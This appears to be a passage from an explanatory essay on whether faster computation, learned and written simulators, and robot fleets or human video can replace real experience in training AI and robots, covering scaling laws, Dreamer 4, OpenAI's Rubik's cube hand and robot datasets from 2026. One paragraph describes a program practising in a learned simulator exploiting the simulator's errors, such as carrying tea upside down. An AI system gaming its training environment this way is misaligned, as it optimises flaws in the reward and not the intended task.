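The network with joint data could also have found the answer more simply, by counting steps without looking at the balls. The robot made one stop per ball, so every recording has as many steps as there are balls, and this network processed the steps one at a time and had a memory. The picture-only networks couldn't count steps, because they saw either the last picture or an average of all of them. To find out whether the joint data helps, researchers would need to test a network that has the same memory and gets the pictures in order,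 but no joint data.

Even if the advantage turns out to be real, it would be hard to generalise from. The task was counting to ten, about a third of the recordings showed a single ball, and with more data the networks without a body nearly caught up. The robot also followed a preprogrammed route, so it never chose what to look at. The experiment supports giving a network a memory more strongly than it supports giving it a body.

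### A body, or data about actions?

In the two most successful experiments, the networks learned from recordings that included causes as well as effects. V-JEPA 2-AC's recordings included the movements of the gripper, and the lamp models' recordings included the movements of the ceiling. None of these networks had a body during training or chose any of the actions. So to plan, a network seems to need some data about actions, but people or even earthquakes can supply the actions.

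Ordinary video already contains some of this data, because it is full of people doing things. A network can see a hand push a cup and the cup move. The Zero-shot World Model learned enough from such scenes to predict the results of pushes that nobody had made. But video doesn't show how hard the hand pushed or squeezed, and it rarely shows why the person acted. The gripper recordings partly solve the first problem by giving the movement in numbers, but they also leave out the force.

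They don't solve the second problem. Suppose the person operating the robot sees from the side that a cup is starting to slip, and opens the gripper to get a better hold. If the robot's camera doesn't show the slip, the network learns that the gripper tends to open just before cups fall, and it may treat the opening as the cause of some falls that would have happened anyway. The learner in the café had the same problem. Having the robot sometimes choose its movements at random could prevent this error, as the coin did.

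A learner that chooses its own actions can also learn from less data. Suppose it wants to know how far it can tilt a mug before the tea spills, and knows only that the angle is between 0 and 64 degrees. It can try 32 degrees first, then 16 or 48 depending on the result, and so on. Each try halves the range, so after six tries it knows the angle to within one degree. A learner that watches other people tilt the mug at random angles would need to see more than a hundred tilts to do equally well on average, because most would be far from the spilling point.

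The best argument for letting a learner act may be that it can then choose examples it will learn from. This fits what Pezzulo and colleagues say about curiosity. Animals look for experiences that will teach them something new, and their brains seem to estimate how much they could learn from a situation. The argument also explains some of the appeal of Sutton's view that machines should learn from their own experience. A passive learner can make up for poorly chosen examples by having more of them. That is easy with internet video but much harder with robot recordings, even if companies use whole fleets to collect them.

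Yet a learner can choose its actions without a body. A program could run the same six tests on a simulated mug, and it would get the right answer as long as the simulated tea poured like real tea.

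## Can faster computation make up for missing experience?

A program could tilt a simulated mug thousands of times while a person tilts a real one once. The argument that a network could get through evolution's experience quickly depends on this kind of speed advantage.

### How much faster is a network?

A passage from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), online as AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, compares the hardware of brains and computers. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second, ten million times as fast. Nerve signals travel at no more than 120 metres a second, so in a hundredth of a second one can go 60 centimetres and back, while light can go 1,500 kilometres and back.

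*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that a computer could think 10,000 times as fast as a person. A transistor can perform a billion operations a second, while a nerve cell can fire 100 impulses a second, a ratio of ten million to one. The 10,000 figure is more cautious because it allows a thousand transistor operations for the work of one nerve impulse.

Ege Erdil (2024) explains what is wrong with such comparisons in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*. A chip does almost nothing useful in one cycle. A neural network's main operation is matrix multiplication, which multiplies the outputs of one layer by the weights leading to the next. Each matrix multiplication takes thousands of cycles. Erdil gives times for the A100, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI. The last row is his estimate for a language model with about 100 layers, each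 needing two multiplications in sequence. A token is a word or part of a word.

| What the A100 does | Time | Clock cycles |
|---|---|---|
| One clock cycle | 0.7 nanoseconds | 1 |
| Read from the nearest memory | about 20 nanoseconds | 30 |
| The quickest possible matrix multiplication | 4.5 microseconds | 6,300 |
| A multiplication large enough to use the chip well | 100 microseconds | 140,000 |
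| Produce one token | 20 milliseconds | 28 million |

So producing one token takes about as long as four impulses from a fast neuron.

Moving data can take a computer as long as doing the arithmetic. A network with 70 billion weights of one byte each fills 70 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100 chip reads about 3.35 terabytes a second from its main memory, so reading every weight once takes about 21 milliseconds, however fast the chip can multiply. The brain avoids this problem because each synapse both stores the strength of its connection and applies it, and trillions of synapses can work at the same time.

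Bostrom points out that the brain can't use much more than a hundred sequential steps for anything it does in under a second. Erdil's model does about 10,000 sequential multiplications per second, so by this measure it is about 100 times faster than the brain, not ten million. It produces 50 tokens a second, perhaps ten times as fast as people talk. Erdil finds that a single chip has no advantage in total computation, because he estimates that the brain does 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the same as one H100.

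These figures describe particular chips, and engineers can build faster ones. Gwern Branwen argues in *llms can be faster* that no law of nature limits models to the speed of human thought, and he points to special chips that already produce text much faster. Cerebras, which makes such chips, reported about 2,100 tokens a second from a 70-billion-weight model in October 2024, about 40 times Erdil's figure. But the robot-arm system V-JEPA 2-AC needed 16 seconds to choose each movement, far longer than a toddler takes to reach for a cup.

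### Waiting for the world

Suppose engineers do build a network that thinks a million times as fast as a person. How much faster it learns depends on how long it has to wait for things to happen. Call the original learning time 1, and let p be the share of it that the learner spends waiting for the world. The rest, 1 − p, is computing. If computing becomes k times faster and the waiting stays the same, the new learning time is p + (1 − p)/k, so

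speed-up = 1 / (p + (1 − p)/k)

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. However large k becomes, the speed-up can't exceed 1/p.

| Share of time spent waiting | Computing 10 times faster | 1,000 times faster | 1,000,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| None | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

By LeCun's estimate, a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 of the roughly 35,000 hours since birth. If the brain uses the other 19,000 hours only to process what it has already seen, then about 46 per cent of the time is spent waiting for new experience, and a brain of unlimited speed would need 22 months instead of four years. In the evolution of real animals, nearly all the time is spent waiting for experience, so faster computing would save almost nothing.

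The formula matters less when someone has already recorded the experience. A million hours of video amounts to 114 years of footage, but a network can process many clips at once without waiting for the events in them to happen. With text and video, p is therefore close to zero until the recordings run out. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the computation used for pre-training grows fourfold each year, while the text on the web grows by only 3 per cent.

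The formula also takes the amount of experience as fixed. A learner that thinks longer about each experience may need fewer experiences, just as the learner in the earlier example needed six well-chosen tilts of a mug while a passive learner needed over a hundred. Researchers have measured this most carefully with text.

### Reading the same text again

Engineers used to train large language models on each document only once. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, found that repeating the data helps, with diminishing returns. If U is the number of different tokens and R the number of extra passes through them, their formula gives the amount of fresh text that would have been as useful:

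effective data = U × [1 + R* (1 − e^(−R/R*))]

They estimated the constant R* at about 15. Four passes over the text, three of them repeats, are then worth 3.7 times the original text, nearly as much as having four times the text. But even endless repetition is worth only 16 times the original.

This formula overestimates how much endless repetition helps. Kim and colleagues trained networks on 200 million tokens of web text, with no limit on computation, and found that too many passes over the text made the networks worse at predicting new text. They were overfitting, or learning details of the training text that don't carry over to other text. Making the networks bigger eventually had the same effect.

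Two well-known methods, weight decay and ensembling, helped. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, so a weight stays large only if the data keeps supporting it. The largest networks did best with weight decay over 30 times stronger than usual. An ensemble is a group of networks that start from different random weights and train on the same text, and whose predictions are averaged. It helps because each network tends to learn different useful features of the data.

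The losses in the table measure how badly a method predicts new text. A loss of 3.75 corresponds to choosing among 43 equally likely tokens, and 3.17 to choosing among 24.

| Method, with 200 million tokens | Loss | Text the standard method would need for the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method at its best settings | 3.75 | the same text |
| Strong weight decay, as network size grows without limit | 3.43 | 2.3 times as much |
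| The same with ensembles, as their number also grows without limit | 3.17 | 5.2 times as much |

The last two rows are extrapolations. The best ensemble Kim and colleagues actually trained, five networks with 1.4 billion weights each, was worth 3.75 times as much text. If each network made 16 passes through the text, as their rule for this size suggests, training all five took 80 times as much computation as training one such network for a single pass. So computation can replace text, but it takes a large increase in computation to match a much smaller increase in text.

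The gain looked much larger in a separate test on mathematical text, where eight networks trained on 4 billion tokens did better on average than one trained on 73 billion. But these networks had already been fully pre-trained, so they mostly had to learn a specialised subject, and the network they beat had used ordinary settings.

Researchers have looked for better rates since then. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, add a penalty for overfitting to the usual formula for the loss. With N weights, U different tokens and R passes in total, it becomes

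loss = E + A/N^α + B/(UR)^β + P (R − 1)^δ (N/U^γ)^κ

The other letters are constants fitted to experiments. More passes lower the third term but raise the last one, the penalty. The penalty is zero for a single pass and grows with the size of the network, so for any given text, more passes eventually do harm. Strong weight decay reduced the penalty by about 70 per cent.

Even with this formula, more computation can make the result worse. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) applied the formula to 100 million tokens in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*. The loss fell to a minimum of 3.35 at 10¹⁹ operations and then rose. When they adjusted weight decay and the learning rate to the size of each run and added ensembles, the loss reached 3.27 with the same computation and kept falling, to just under 3.20 with ten times as much. That tenfold increase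 only reduced the model's uncertainty about the next token from the equivalent of about 26 equally likely options to about 24.

Other methods change the text. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) hid random words from the network during part of its training, which makes passages harder to memorise. They estimate that, added to strong weight decay, this helped as much as having 1.3 times the data. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) had a language model write up to 32 new versions of each document. Training on these alongside the originals helped as much as having 1.48 times the data, though further versions would probably have added little. Inserting explanations of how each part of a document leads to the next helped as much as having 1.8 times the data.

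That last experiment doesn't show what computation can do alone, because the new versions were generated by Llama 3.1, which was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, 75,000 times as many as the networks in the experiment were trained on. Some of the gain may come from Llama's knowledge. Kim and colleagues expect similar gains from a generator trained on the same limited text, but they didn't have the resources to test this.

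By the age of thirteen, a child has heard about 100 million words, slightly fewer than the 200 million tokens these networks used contain. The networks still can't reliably follow instructions, even though some were trained with a lot of computation for their size. The comparison isn't quite fair, since a thirteen-year-old has also spent years seeing and handling things, and web text isn't conversation. But it suggests that a lack of computing time isn't the main reason networks fall short of people. Going over the text again has so far helped about as much as having five times more text would, while the largest language models train on roughly 100,000 times as many words as a child hears.

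### Two hours of Atari

In games, researchers have reduced the need for experience much further. In *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye et al., 2021), a program called EfficientZero played each of 26 old video games for about two hours. Its median score was 109 per cent of a human tester's, and the testers had also practised for about two hours. DQN, which made such games a standard test in 2015, needed 500 times as much play to do about as well.

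EfficientZero learns a model of the game from its own play and uses it before each move to compare many possible sequences of moves. It also searches stored moments of play again with its improved model, so it can learn several things from the same few seconds. Much of the 500-fold reduction in the experience it needs therefore comes from a better algorithm, though that algorithm needs a lot of computation for each moment of play.

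This is the best evidence that a network can learn as much as a person from the same amount of new experience. But the human testers already knew what ladders, balls and enemies were, while EfficientZero had to learn this from the screen. People seem to rely on such prior knowledge. Dubey and colleagues (2018) found that people finished a simple game in about two minutes, but took over twenty when the pictures no longer showed what the objects were and what one could do with them. However, an Atari game has only a few objects, which behave in exactly the same way every time. There is far more to learn about in a kitchen, and two hours of experience there would cover much less of it.

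### Practising inside a learned simulator

A learned simulator is a network trained on recorded experience to generate what would happen next, so that a learner can use it in place of the world. EfficientZero's model of the game simulates a few moves at a time. More recent systems generate whole scenes in which a learner can practise indefinitely.

Researchers often test such systems on finding diamonds in Minecraft, a video game set in a large world made of blocks. A player has to gather wood, make tools, use them to make better tools, and dig. Experienced players need about 20 minutes. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes Dreamer 3, the first program to find diamonds from scratch without human examples. It needed up to 100 million steps in the game, or 58 days of continuous play at the usual 20 steps a second.

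Its successor, Dreamer 4, learned without playing the game at all. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained it in three stages:

1. A network learns from recordings of people playing to predict the next picture from the earlier pictures and the player's mouse and keyboard actions.
2. The network also learns to imitate the players' actions and to predict when they will complete a task, such as making a tool.
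3. The program practises inside the network's predictions. Each attempt starts from a recorded moment and continues with generated pictures, and the program comes to favour actions that lead to more predicted success.

Dreamer 4 then played the real game and found diamonds, which takes over 20,000 actions, but it succeeded in fewer than one game in a hundred. It had learned from about 2,500 hours of recorded play. An earlier OpenAI system had used a hundred times as much data and found no diamonds. As with V-JEPA 2-AC, only a small part of the recordings had to include actions, because the network could learn most of how the game works from video alone.

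In the third stage, computation replaces experience. The program can try actions that nobody took in the recordings of play and get their results from the network, at least as far as the network's predictions are right.

A learned simulator isn't necessarily faster than the world. Dreamer 4's network needs four passes to generate each picture, and on one chip it runs at about the speed of the game. Engineers save time by running many copies at once, and nothing breaks when the program makes a mistake. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 generates a much wider variety of scenes that a user can move through. According to Hafner and colleagues, such general systems still have trouble with the exact physics of objects and often need many chips to run one scene at normal speed. Both problems limit their use for training.

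### What a learned simulator can't contain

Suppose a network learns from thousands of recordings of ceramic and glass cups, then simulates a cup made of a new plastic. The recordings are consistent with the new cup either bouncing or shattering. Whichever the real cup would do, the network trains on the same recordings and produces the same simulation. If the simulated cup bounces, that is because of the network's design, such as a tendency to treat all plastics alike. A good built-in assumption will often lead to the right answer, but running the simulator a billion times can't show whether the assumption is right.

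Information theory has a general version of this argument, the data processing inequality. Let W be a fact about the world, D the recorded data, and S whatever a simulator trained on D produces. Then

I(W; S) ≤ I(W; D)

where I(W; D) is the number of bits by which knowing D reduces uncertainty about W. Processing data can lose information about the world, but it can't add any.

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. Its only data was the rules, which fit on a page or two, yet it became better than any human player. Taken alone, the inequality seems to rule out this result. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses AlphaZero to show that the inequality assumes a learner with unlimited computing power, which could work out the best move in any position from the rules. A real learner can't work out all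 of these moves, so the results of long computation are new to it.

Finzi and colleagues therefore define epiplexity as the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. They illustrate it with rows of 64 cells, each on or off. A rule determines each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. They applied a rule 48 times to random starting rows and trained a language model to predict the final row from the first.

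Three equally short rules, each a few lines of code, generated very different training data. The first produced a pattern so regular that the network learned it quickly and then had nothing more to learn. The second produced what looked like pure noise, and the network made no progress. The third produced rows with complicated patterns that the network could gradually learn to predict, so the loss kept falling as training continued.

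Similarly, in chess, the network learned more structure when it received a game's final position first and had to predict the moves than when it received the moves first, although both versions contain the same information. Predicting the position from the moves only requires keeping track of the pieces, while working back from the position requires a better understanding of the board.

This explains how a learned simulator can be useful without containing new facts. A network may have learned from video how cups tip and liquids flow, but not what to do when a full cup starts to slide off a tray. The answer may be implicit in what it has learned, and the network can find it through thousands of simulated attempts. People seem to do something similar when they rehearse a difficult conversation in their heads.

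Structure of this kind is only valuable if it resembles what the learner needs to know, and Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity doesn't guarantee this. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) tested language models trained first on artificial data, some of it from systems of cells like these, and then on text. The artificial data could help when text was scarce, but when the total computation was the same, training on natural text alone worked at least as well.

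AlphaZero also practised with the exact and complete rules of chess, so a winning move in practice was a winning move in a tournament. No learner has such rules for a kitchen, so a learned simulator has to estimate them from recordings, and a program that practises in it is rewarded for finding the simulator's mistakes. If simulated tea sometimes stays in an upside-down cup, a program that has to carry tea quickly may learn to carry the cup upside down. More practice makes this worse because it gives the program more time to find such errors.

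To reduce errors, Hafner and colleagues started every attempt from a real recorded moment, discouraged the program from straying far from what the human players did, and changed the form of the network's predictions so that small errors build up less over long sequences. These measures work by keeping the program close to the data, which also limits how much it can discover for itself.

Models of everyday physics are likely to be wrong where accuracy matters most. V-JEPA and the video model Wan, for example, both had trouble with impacts. A robot that practised putting down cups in a simulator with the same weakness might learn to put them down too hard, and a faster computer would only let it learn this mistake sooner.

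By the waiting formula, if a learned simulator could replace 99 per cent of a robot's real-world practice time, the robot could learn up to 100 times faster. But the robot can't use the simulator to find out what the simulator gets wrong, so it would have to discover those errors in the remaining 1 per cent, when it handles real objects such as its first cup.

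## Can experience itself be gathered faster?

Engineers can collect more robot practice per day by building many robots and pooling what they learn, or by using a simulator, a program that uses human-written rules to compute how a physical scene changes. Unlike a learned simulator, it doesn't need recordings of falling cups, because its programmers already know how fast things fall. It can also run faster than real time.

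A person who is awake for 16 hours a day has 16 × 365 × 20 ≈ 117,000 hours of waking experience by age 20. A thousand robots that each work 16 hours a day collect 16,000 hours a day, so they match this in about a week. The last column of the table assumes a simulator that produces a million hours of experience every hour, for instance by running 10,000 copies of a robot at 100 times normal speed.

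| Waking experience | Hours | 1,000 robots | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person to age 20 | 117,000 | 1 week | 7 minutes |
| A million years | 5.8 billion | 1,000 years | 8 months |
| Six million years, since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees | 35 billion | 6,000 years | 4 years |
| 600 million years, roughly the age of nervous systems | 3.5 trillion | 600,000 years | 400 years |

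A modest fleet can gather as much experience as a person does in childhood, but only a very fast simulator can come anywhere near the amount gathered over evolution. These figures also count only one creature at a time, whereas our ancestors lived in large populations.

### Many short lives

A thousand robots working for a week never see anything that takes longer than a week. They can't learn how a tomato plant grows or how a kitchen changes over a year. Badly prepared manioc can take years to make people ill, so a thousand people who each ate it for a week might well conclude that it was safe.

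Splitting the hours among many robots also breaks up sequences in which each attempt depends on the last. The learner with the mug needed six tilts, one after another, to find the spilling point to within a degree. Robots that all tilt at once can't use each other's results, so the job takes 63 of them, one for each whole degree from 1 to 63. They finish in a sixth of the time but need about ten times as many tilts. Many skills similarly build on earlier ones, as when a child learns to grip before learning to pour. Engineers can copy what one robot has learned to all the others, which is impossible with children, but a robot still has to learn to grip before it can learn to pour.

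The order matters even more in a replay of evolution, because each generation descends from the one before. In a footnote on giving simulated creatures robotic bodies, Shulman and Bostrom mention that this approach would be slow and expensive, and that it would be difficult to build robots that could survive and reproduce in the wild. Adding more robots would do little to speed it up. If a generation lasts a year, a million generations take a million years, whether each one has a thousand robots or a billion.

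A fleet of robots encounters more variety than one person does. A thousand robots in a thousand kitchens will come across more kinds of cup in a week than most people do in 20 years.

### A robot hand and a Rubik's cube

A written simulator moves a scene forward in tiny steps. At each step it adds up the forces on an object, such as gravity and the push of a finger, and updates the object's velocity v and position x:

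v ← v + (F/m) Δt

x ← x + v Δt

Here F is the total force, m the object's mass and Δt the length of the step. A falling cup is easy to simulate because gravity is the only large force on it. When the cup touches something, the program also has to calculate where the surfaces meet and how hard they push on each other.

Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, describe how OpenAI used such a simulator to train a network to control a five-fingered hand. They built the simulated cube from 26 small blocks and cut the blocks' edges back by about a millimetre and a half, because the cube jammed too easily when they were perfectly sharp. Ordinary software worked out which faces to turn, and the network only had to learn how to turn them. It learned by reinforcement, gaining 5 points for each completed move and losing 20 for dropping the cube.

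The network practised with one toy for about 13,000 simulated years, roughly the waking experience of a thousand 20-year-olds. This took several months on 920 machines with 32 processor cores each. Assuming it took six months, the simulator produced about 26,000 hours of experience per hour, or close to one hour per core. So each core probably simulated the hand at roughly real speed, and most of the gain came from running thousands of copies. At that rate, simulating a million years of waking life would take about 26 years.

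The simulated attempts were also very short. Each ended when the hand dropped the cube, ran out of time on a move or completed 50 moves, which a well-trained network could do in a few minutes. The real hand's tendons wore out, and OpenAI's engineers had to redesign parts of the hand to make them last longer. The network could not have learned to spare the tendons, because no simulated attempt lasted long enough for them to wear.

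OpenAI had used even more simulated experience, about 40,000 years, to train OpenAI Five, which plays the team video game Dota 2. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), by OpenAI's Dota team, describes the system. OpenAI Five beat the world champions, but it had the advantage of practising in the actual game. A robot hand trained in a simulator has to work in the physical world, where it usually does worse. Engineers call this loss of performance the sim-to-real gap.

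### Varying the physics

Domain randomisation reduces the gap by varying the simulated physics during training. Engineers rarely know the exact friction between a robot's fingertip and a cube, but if the network practises with many values, the real one will probably fall among them. Akkaya and colleagues also varied the cube's size and weight, gravity, the delay before a movement and the look of the scene. They added random pushes to stand for anything the simulator had left out.

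Choosing the ranges by hand is slow, so they automated it:

1. Start with a single simulated world, with settings based on measurements of the real hand.
2. Pick one setting, such as friction, and fix it at the edge of its current range, while the others vary at random.
3. Test the network repeatedly in such worlds.
4. If it does well on average, widen the range for that setting. If it does badly, narrow it.
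5. Keep training the network on worlds from the current ranges, and return to step 2.

By the end, gravity varied from 6 to 14 metres per second per second (the true value is 9.8), and the heaviest cube weighed more than four times as much as the lightest. Akkaya and colleagues measured the effect on a simpler task, in which the hand turns a plain block to as many as 50 positions in a row.

| How the engineers chose the ranges | Average successes in simulation | Average successes on the real hand |
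|---|---|---|
| By hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatically, with the same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatically, with much more training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

Each network had only ten attempts on the real hand, so the last column is imprecise, but the difference between the first two rows is large. In the simulator, those two networks performed almost equally well. An older network, which had averaged 18.8 successes on OpenAI's earlier equipment, averaged only 4.0 after the team changed the hand and the set-up around it.

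Randomising the lighting, colours and camera positions in the training pictures also mattered. Without this, a network misjudged the cube's orientation by an average of 4 degrees in simulated pictures and 129 degrees in real ones, which is no better than guessing. With it, the average errors were 6.5 and 7.8 degrees.

The best network solved a fully scrambled Rubik's cube in two of ten attempts and a half-scrambled one in six of ten. The researchers tested this in reverse by having the robot hand scramble a solved cube, which takes the same moves. These results relied on a cube with built-in sensors that measured the angles of its faces. With cameras alone, the hand solved the half-scrambled cube twice and never solved the fully scrambled one. A network trained with manually chosen ranges averaged fewer than two moves before it failed.

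The network partly learned how each new cube behaved while handling it. In simulated tests, the first flip of the cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which took about 4 seconds. When the researchers disabled a joint mid-attempt, the network began to fail more often and then gradually recovered. None of its weights changed, so this resembles in-context learning in language models. The real hand could also turn the cube while wearing a rubber glove, although the network had not been trained for that.

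Randomisation makes the task much harder to learn, since the network has to practise in thousands of different simulated worlds. This probably explains part of the 13,000 years.

### Why walking transfers better than handling cups

Construction Physics' *How to Train Your Robot*, an overview from October 2026, explains that simulators represent walking fairly accurately because engineers understand the forces well. Figure AI, for example, taught a humanoid robot to walk by training thousands of simulated copies. Drones and four-legged robots also learn well this way. A walking robot is mostly made of stiff parts of known weight, and it can correct small errors as it goes. If one foot lands a centimetre too far left, the next step can make up for it.

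Handling objects leaves less room for error. Suppose two fingers hold a mug from opposite sides, each pressing with force F. Friction keeps the mug from slipping only if

2μF ≥ mg

where m is the mug's mass, g is the strength of gravity and μ measures how well the surfaces grip. A 300-gram mug weighs about 3 newtons. If μ is 0.5, each finger has to press with at least 3 newtons. If the mug is wet and μ falls to 0.25, they need 6. A robot that has learned in a dry simulator to use just enough force will drop the wet mug. Domain randomisation can teach it to press harder to be safe, but then it may crush a paper cup. To do better, it has to notice when a cup begins to slip, and the simulator has to get the slipping right.

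Whether a cup slips depends on microscopic roughness, tiny changes of shape where finger and cup press together, and constantly changing contacts, all of which are hard to measure and model. The Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg notes that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

Cloth and fluids are also hard to simulate quickly. Six numbers describe a rigid mug's position and orientation. A towel represented as a grid of 100 by 100 points needs 30,000 numbers, and every fold brings new parts of the towel into contact. Tea has no fixed shape, and it can splash, split up and flow back together. Using fewer points makes a simulation less accurate, while using more makes it slower and sacrifices some of the speed that made simulation attractive.

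Simulators are improving, though. SBS News' *엔비디아, 2세대 로봇 두뇌 공개…"시연 5번에 95% 성공"* reports that Isaac Lab 3.0, which Nvidia presented in November 2026, can simulate cables, cloth and many-jointed robot hands while training thousands of robots at once. Nvidia says simulation, once used mainly to teach humanoids to walk, now also teaches more delicate work.

### The 100,000-year data gap

Robots can avoid the errors of simulated contact by learning from real objects, but there is little data of this kind. Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, an editorial in the journal Science Robotics, compared it with the text and images that companies use to train large AI models. He put these at about 100,000 years' worth, the time a person would need to read and view them. (This seems about right. At 250 words a minute, reading the 15 trillion tokens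 behind Llama 3.1 without a break would take roughly 86,000 years.)

A robot needs training recordings that combine video with the commands that moved the robot. People usually make these by teleoperation, steering a robot by remote control through a task such as folding a towel. The largest dataset Goldberg knew of held about one year of recordings, which many people and robots had collected in less than a year. At that rate, a robot dataset as large as a language model's would take 100,000 years to collect.

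The estimate depends on three uncertain assumptions. One is that a robot needs as much data as a language model. Measured the same way, a 20-year-old has about 13 years of waking experience, so a robot that learned as efficiently as people do would need far less than 100,000 years. The question at issue is whether any robot could learn that efficiently without an evolved brain.

Goldberg also kept the rate of collection constant to make his point, but companies can buy more robots. Amazon already runs over a million, according to R&D World's *NVIDIA-backed robotics startup RLWRLD targets dexterous labor worth trillions with RLDX-1*. If each recorded 16 hours a day, they would gather 100,000 years of data in about eight weeks. But most of it would show the same movements in the same kinds of building. Goldberg makes this point about industrial robots in general, and it is a better argument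 than his 100,000-year estimate. A general-purpose robot needs varied data, and companies can collect that from real work only if their robots can already do varied work.

Goldberg's third assumption is that recordings of people can't replace recordings of robots. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, much of it showing people cooking, stacking cups or folding laundry, but he says software can't yet recover the exact movements of fingers and objects from flat pictures. He doesn't expect this to change soon.

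Goldberg accepts that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, but rather than wait 100,000 years, he proposes starting with narrow jobs and combining learning with older engineering methods, such as planning movements by geometry. Working robots would then collect data that improves them and prepares them for related jobs. Waymo's driverless taxis already do this, as do the parcel-sorting robots of Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded. In four years, Ambi's robots collected 22 years of data while sorting more than 100 million parcels. This far exceeds the one-year dataset in his estimate, although it covers little besides parcels.

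Roboticists disagree about how much progress they can make with data alone. The Robot Report describes a companion article in which researchers from MIT, Georgia Tech and ETH Zurich set out both sides of the argument. It contrasts Goldberg's view with that of Elon Musk and Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang, who believe that enough training data will produce humanoid robots capable of surgery or factory work within a few years.

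### Recording people instead of robots

Since Goldberg wrote, companies have mostly got round the shortage by recording people. Teleoperation needs a robot and an operator for every hour of data, and the operator often can't feel what the robot is touching. Xiaomi collected data without robots by having people carry handheld grippers fitted with cameras around homes, shops and factories. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes training a model on more than 100,000 hours of these recordings. Xiaomi then trained the model further, partly on over 7,200 hours of data from real robots in people's homes, according to ETV Bharat's *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026).

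Other companies put cameras on people's heads. Dyna Robotics (2026) says it trained its model DYNA-2 on over a million hours of such video. Infobae's *Nvidia presentó un modelo de IA que enseña a robots* (2026) reports that Nvidia combined three kinds of data for GR00T 2, the robot model it presented in November 2026. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) describes LingBot-VLA, a model that learned only from robot data, collected on nine kinds of two-armed robots.

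| Model | Hours from real robots | Hours from handheld grippers | Hours of first-person human video |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VLA (January 2026) | about 20,000 | none | none |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 (July 2026) | over 7,200 | over 100,000 | none |
| DYNA-2 (August 2026) | none in pre-training | none | over 1,000,000 |
| GR00T 2 (November 2026) | 23,500 | 10,184 | 402,730 |

By Goldberg's measure, 23,500 hours is 2.7 years, and even the largest of these collections is nearly 900 times smaller than a language model's. The collections look much bigger when compared with a childhood. GR00T 2 had more hours from real robots than the 16,000 a four-year-old has been awake, and DYNA-2 had more video than eight people see by the age of 20. No robot handles things as well as a four-year-old, and a lack of hours can't fully explain why. The child may have an evolved head start or a better way of learning.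 The child's hours are also better, because they include touch and the freedom to try things out.

First-person video partly addresses Goldberg's objection to YouTube because it shows hands at work from roughly where a robot's cameras would be. Nvidia also used wrist cameras and hand tracking for an earlier collection of 20,854 hours. R&D World describes a hotel manager in Seoul who wears body cameras once a month while folding napkins and polishing wine glasses for the robotics company RLWRLD.

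A model can also learn from video that has no record of movements. DreamDojo, a learned simulator from Nvidia, gives each change from one frame to the next a short code that stands in for the missing action. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia's DreamDojo is an open source world model for robot training*, DreamDojo trained this way on 44,000 hours of human video. The researchers then adapted it to a particular robot to predict the results of that robot's real commands.

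### Does more data keep helping?

A scaling law is a formula for how a model improves as its data, size or computation grows. In language models, the error falls by a roughly constant factor each time the data grows tenfold, so companies can predict how much a model will improve with more data. *RoboJEPA*, a paper from October 2026, still calls scaling laws in robotics largely an open question, because good interaction data is scarce.

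Several companies report that robots succeed more often when trained on more data. LingBot-VLA's success rate kept rising as its data grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours. Xiaomi found that more training data raised its robots' success rate in unfamiliar surroundings from about 25 to 75 per cent, and helped much more than a bigger model did, according to The Decoder's *Xiaomi-Robotics-1 shows that more data beats bigger models*.

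Dyna makes the largest claim. Rzeczpospolita's *Jak wytresować robota. Potrzebuje miliona godzin nagrań* reports that the company trained versions of its model on between 1,000 and a million hours of human video and tested them on 39 robot tasks. Performance improved with more video. Dyna calls this the first scaling law for transfer from humans to robots, and says that success in precise manufacturing tasks rose from 20 per cent to between 80 and 90 per cent. These are a company's claims about its own product, and other laboratories would have to repeat the tests to confirm them.

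Nvidia's test measures the benefit of human video more directly. *Nvidia научила роботов перенимать навыки у людей* (2026) reports that a real robot's success rate over 72 tasks rose from 50 to 70 per cent as Nvidia went from using none of its human video to using all of it. This too is the company's own figure. If it is right, watching people helps robots a good deal, but the robot still failed in three attempts out of ten after 400,000 hours of video.

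Making robots reliable just by adding data could require a very large amount of it. If each tenfold increase in data halved the failure rate, a robot that fails once in four attempts would need 100,000 times as much data to fail less than once in a hundred. Precision may also need a different kind of data. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) distinguishes breadth, the ability to deal with new objects and places, from depth, the accuracy of the physical skill, and finds them largely independent. A robot might therefore recognise every kind of cup but still set them down clumsily.

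### Robots in late 2026

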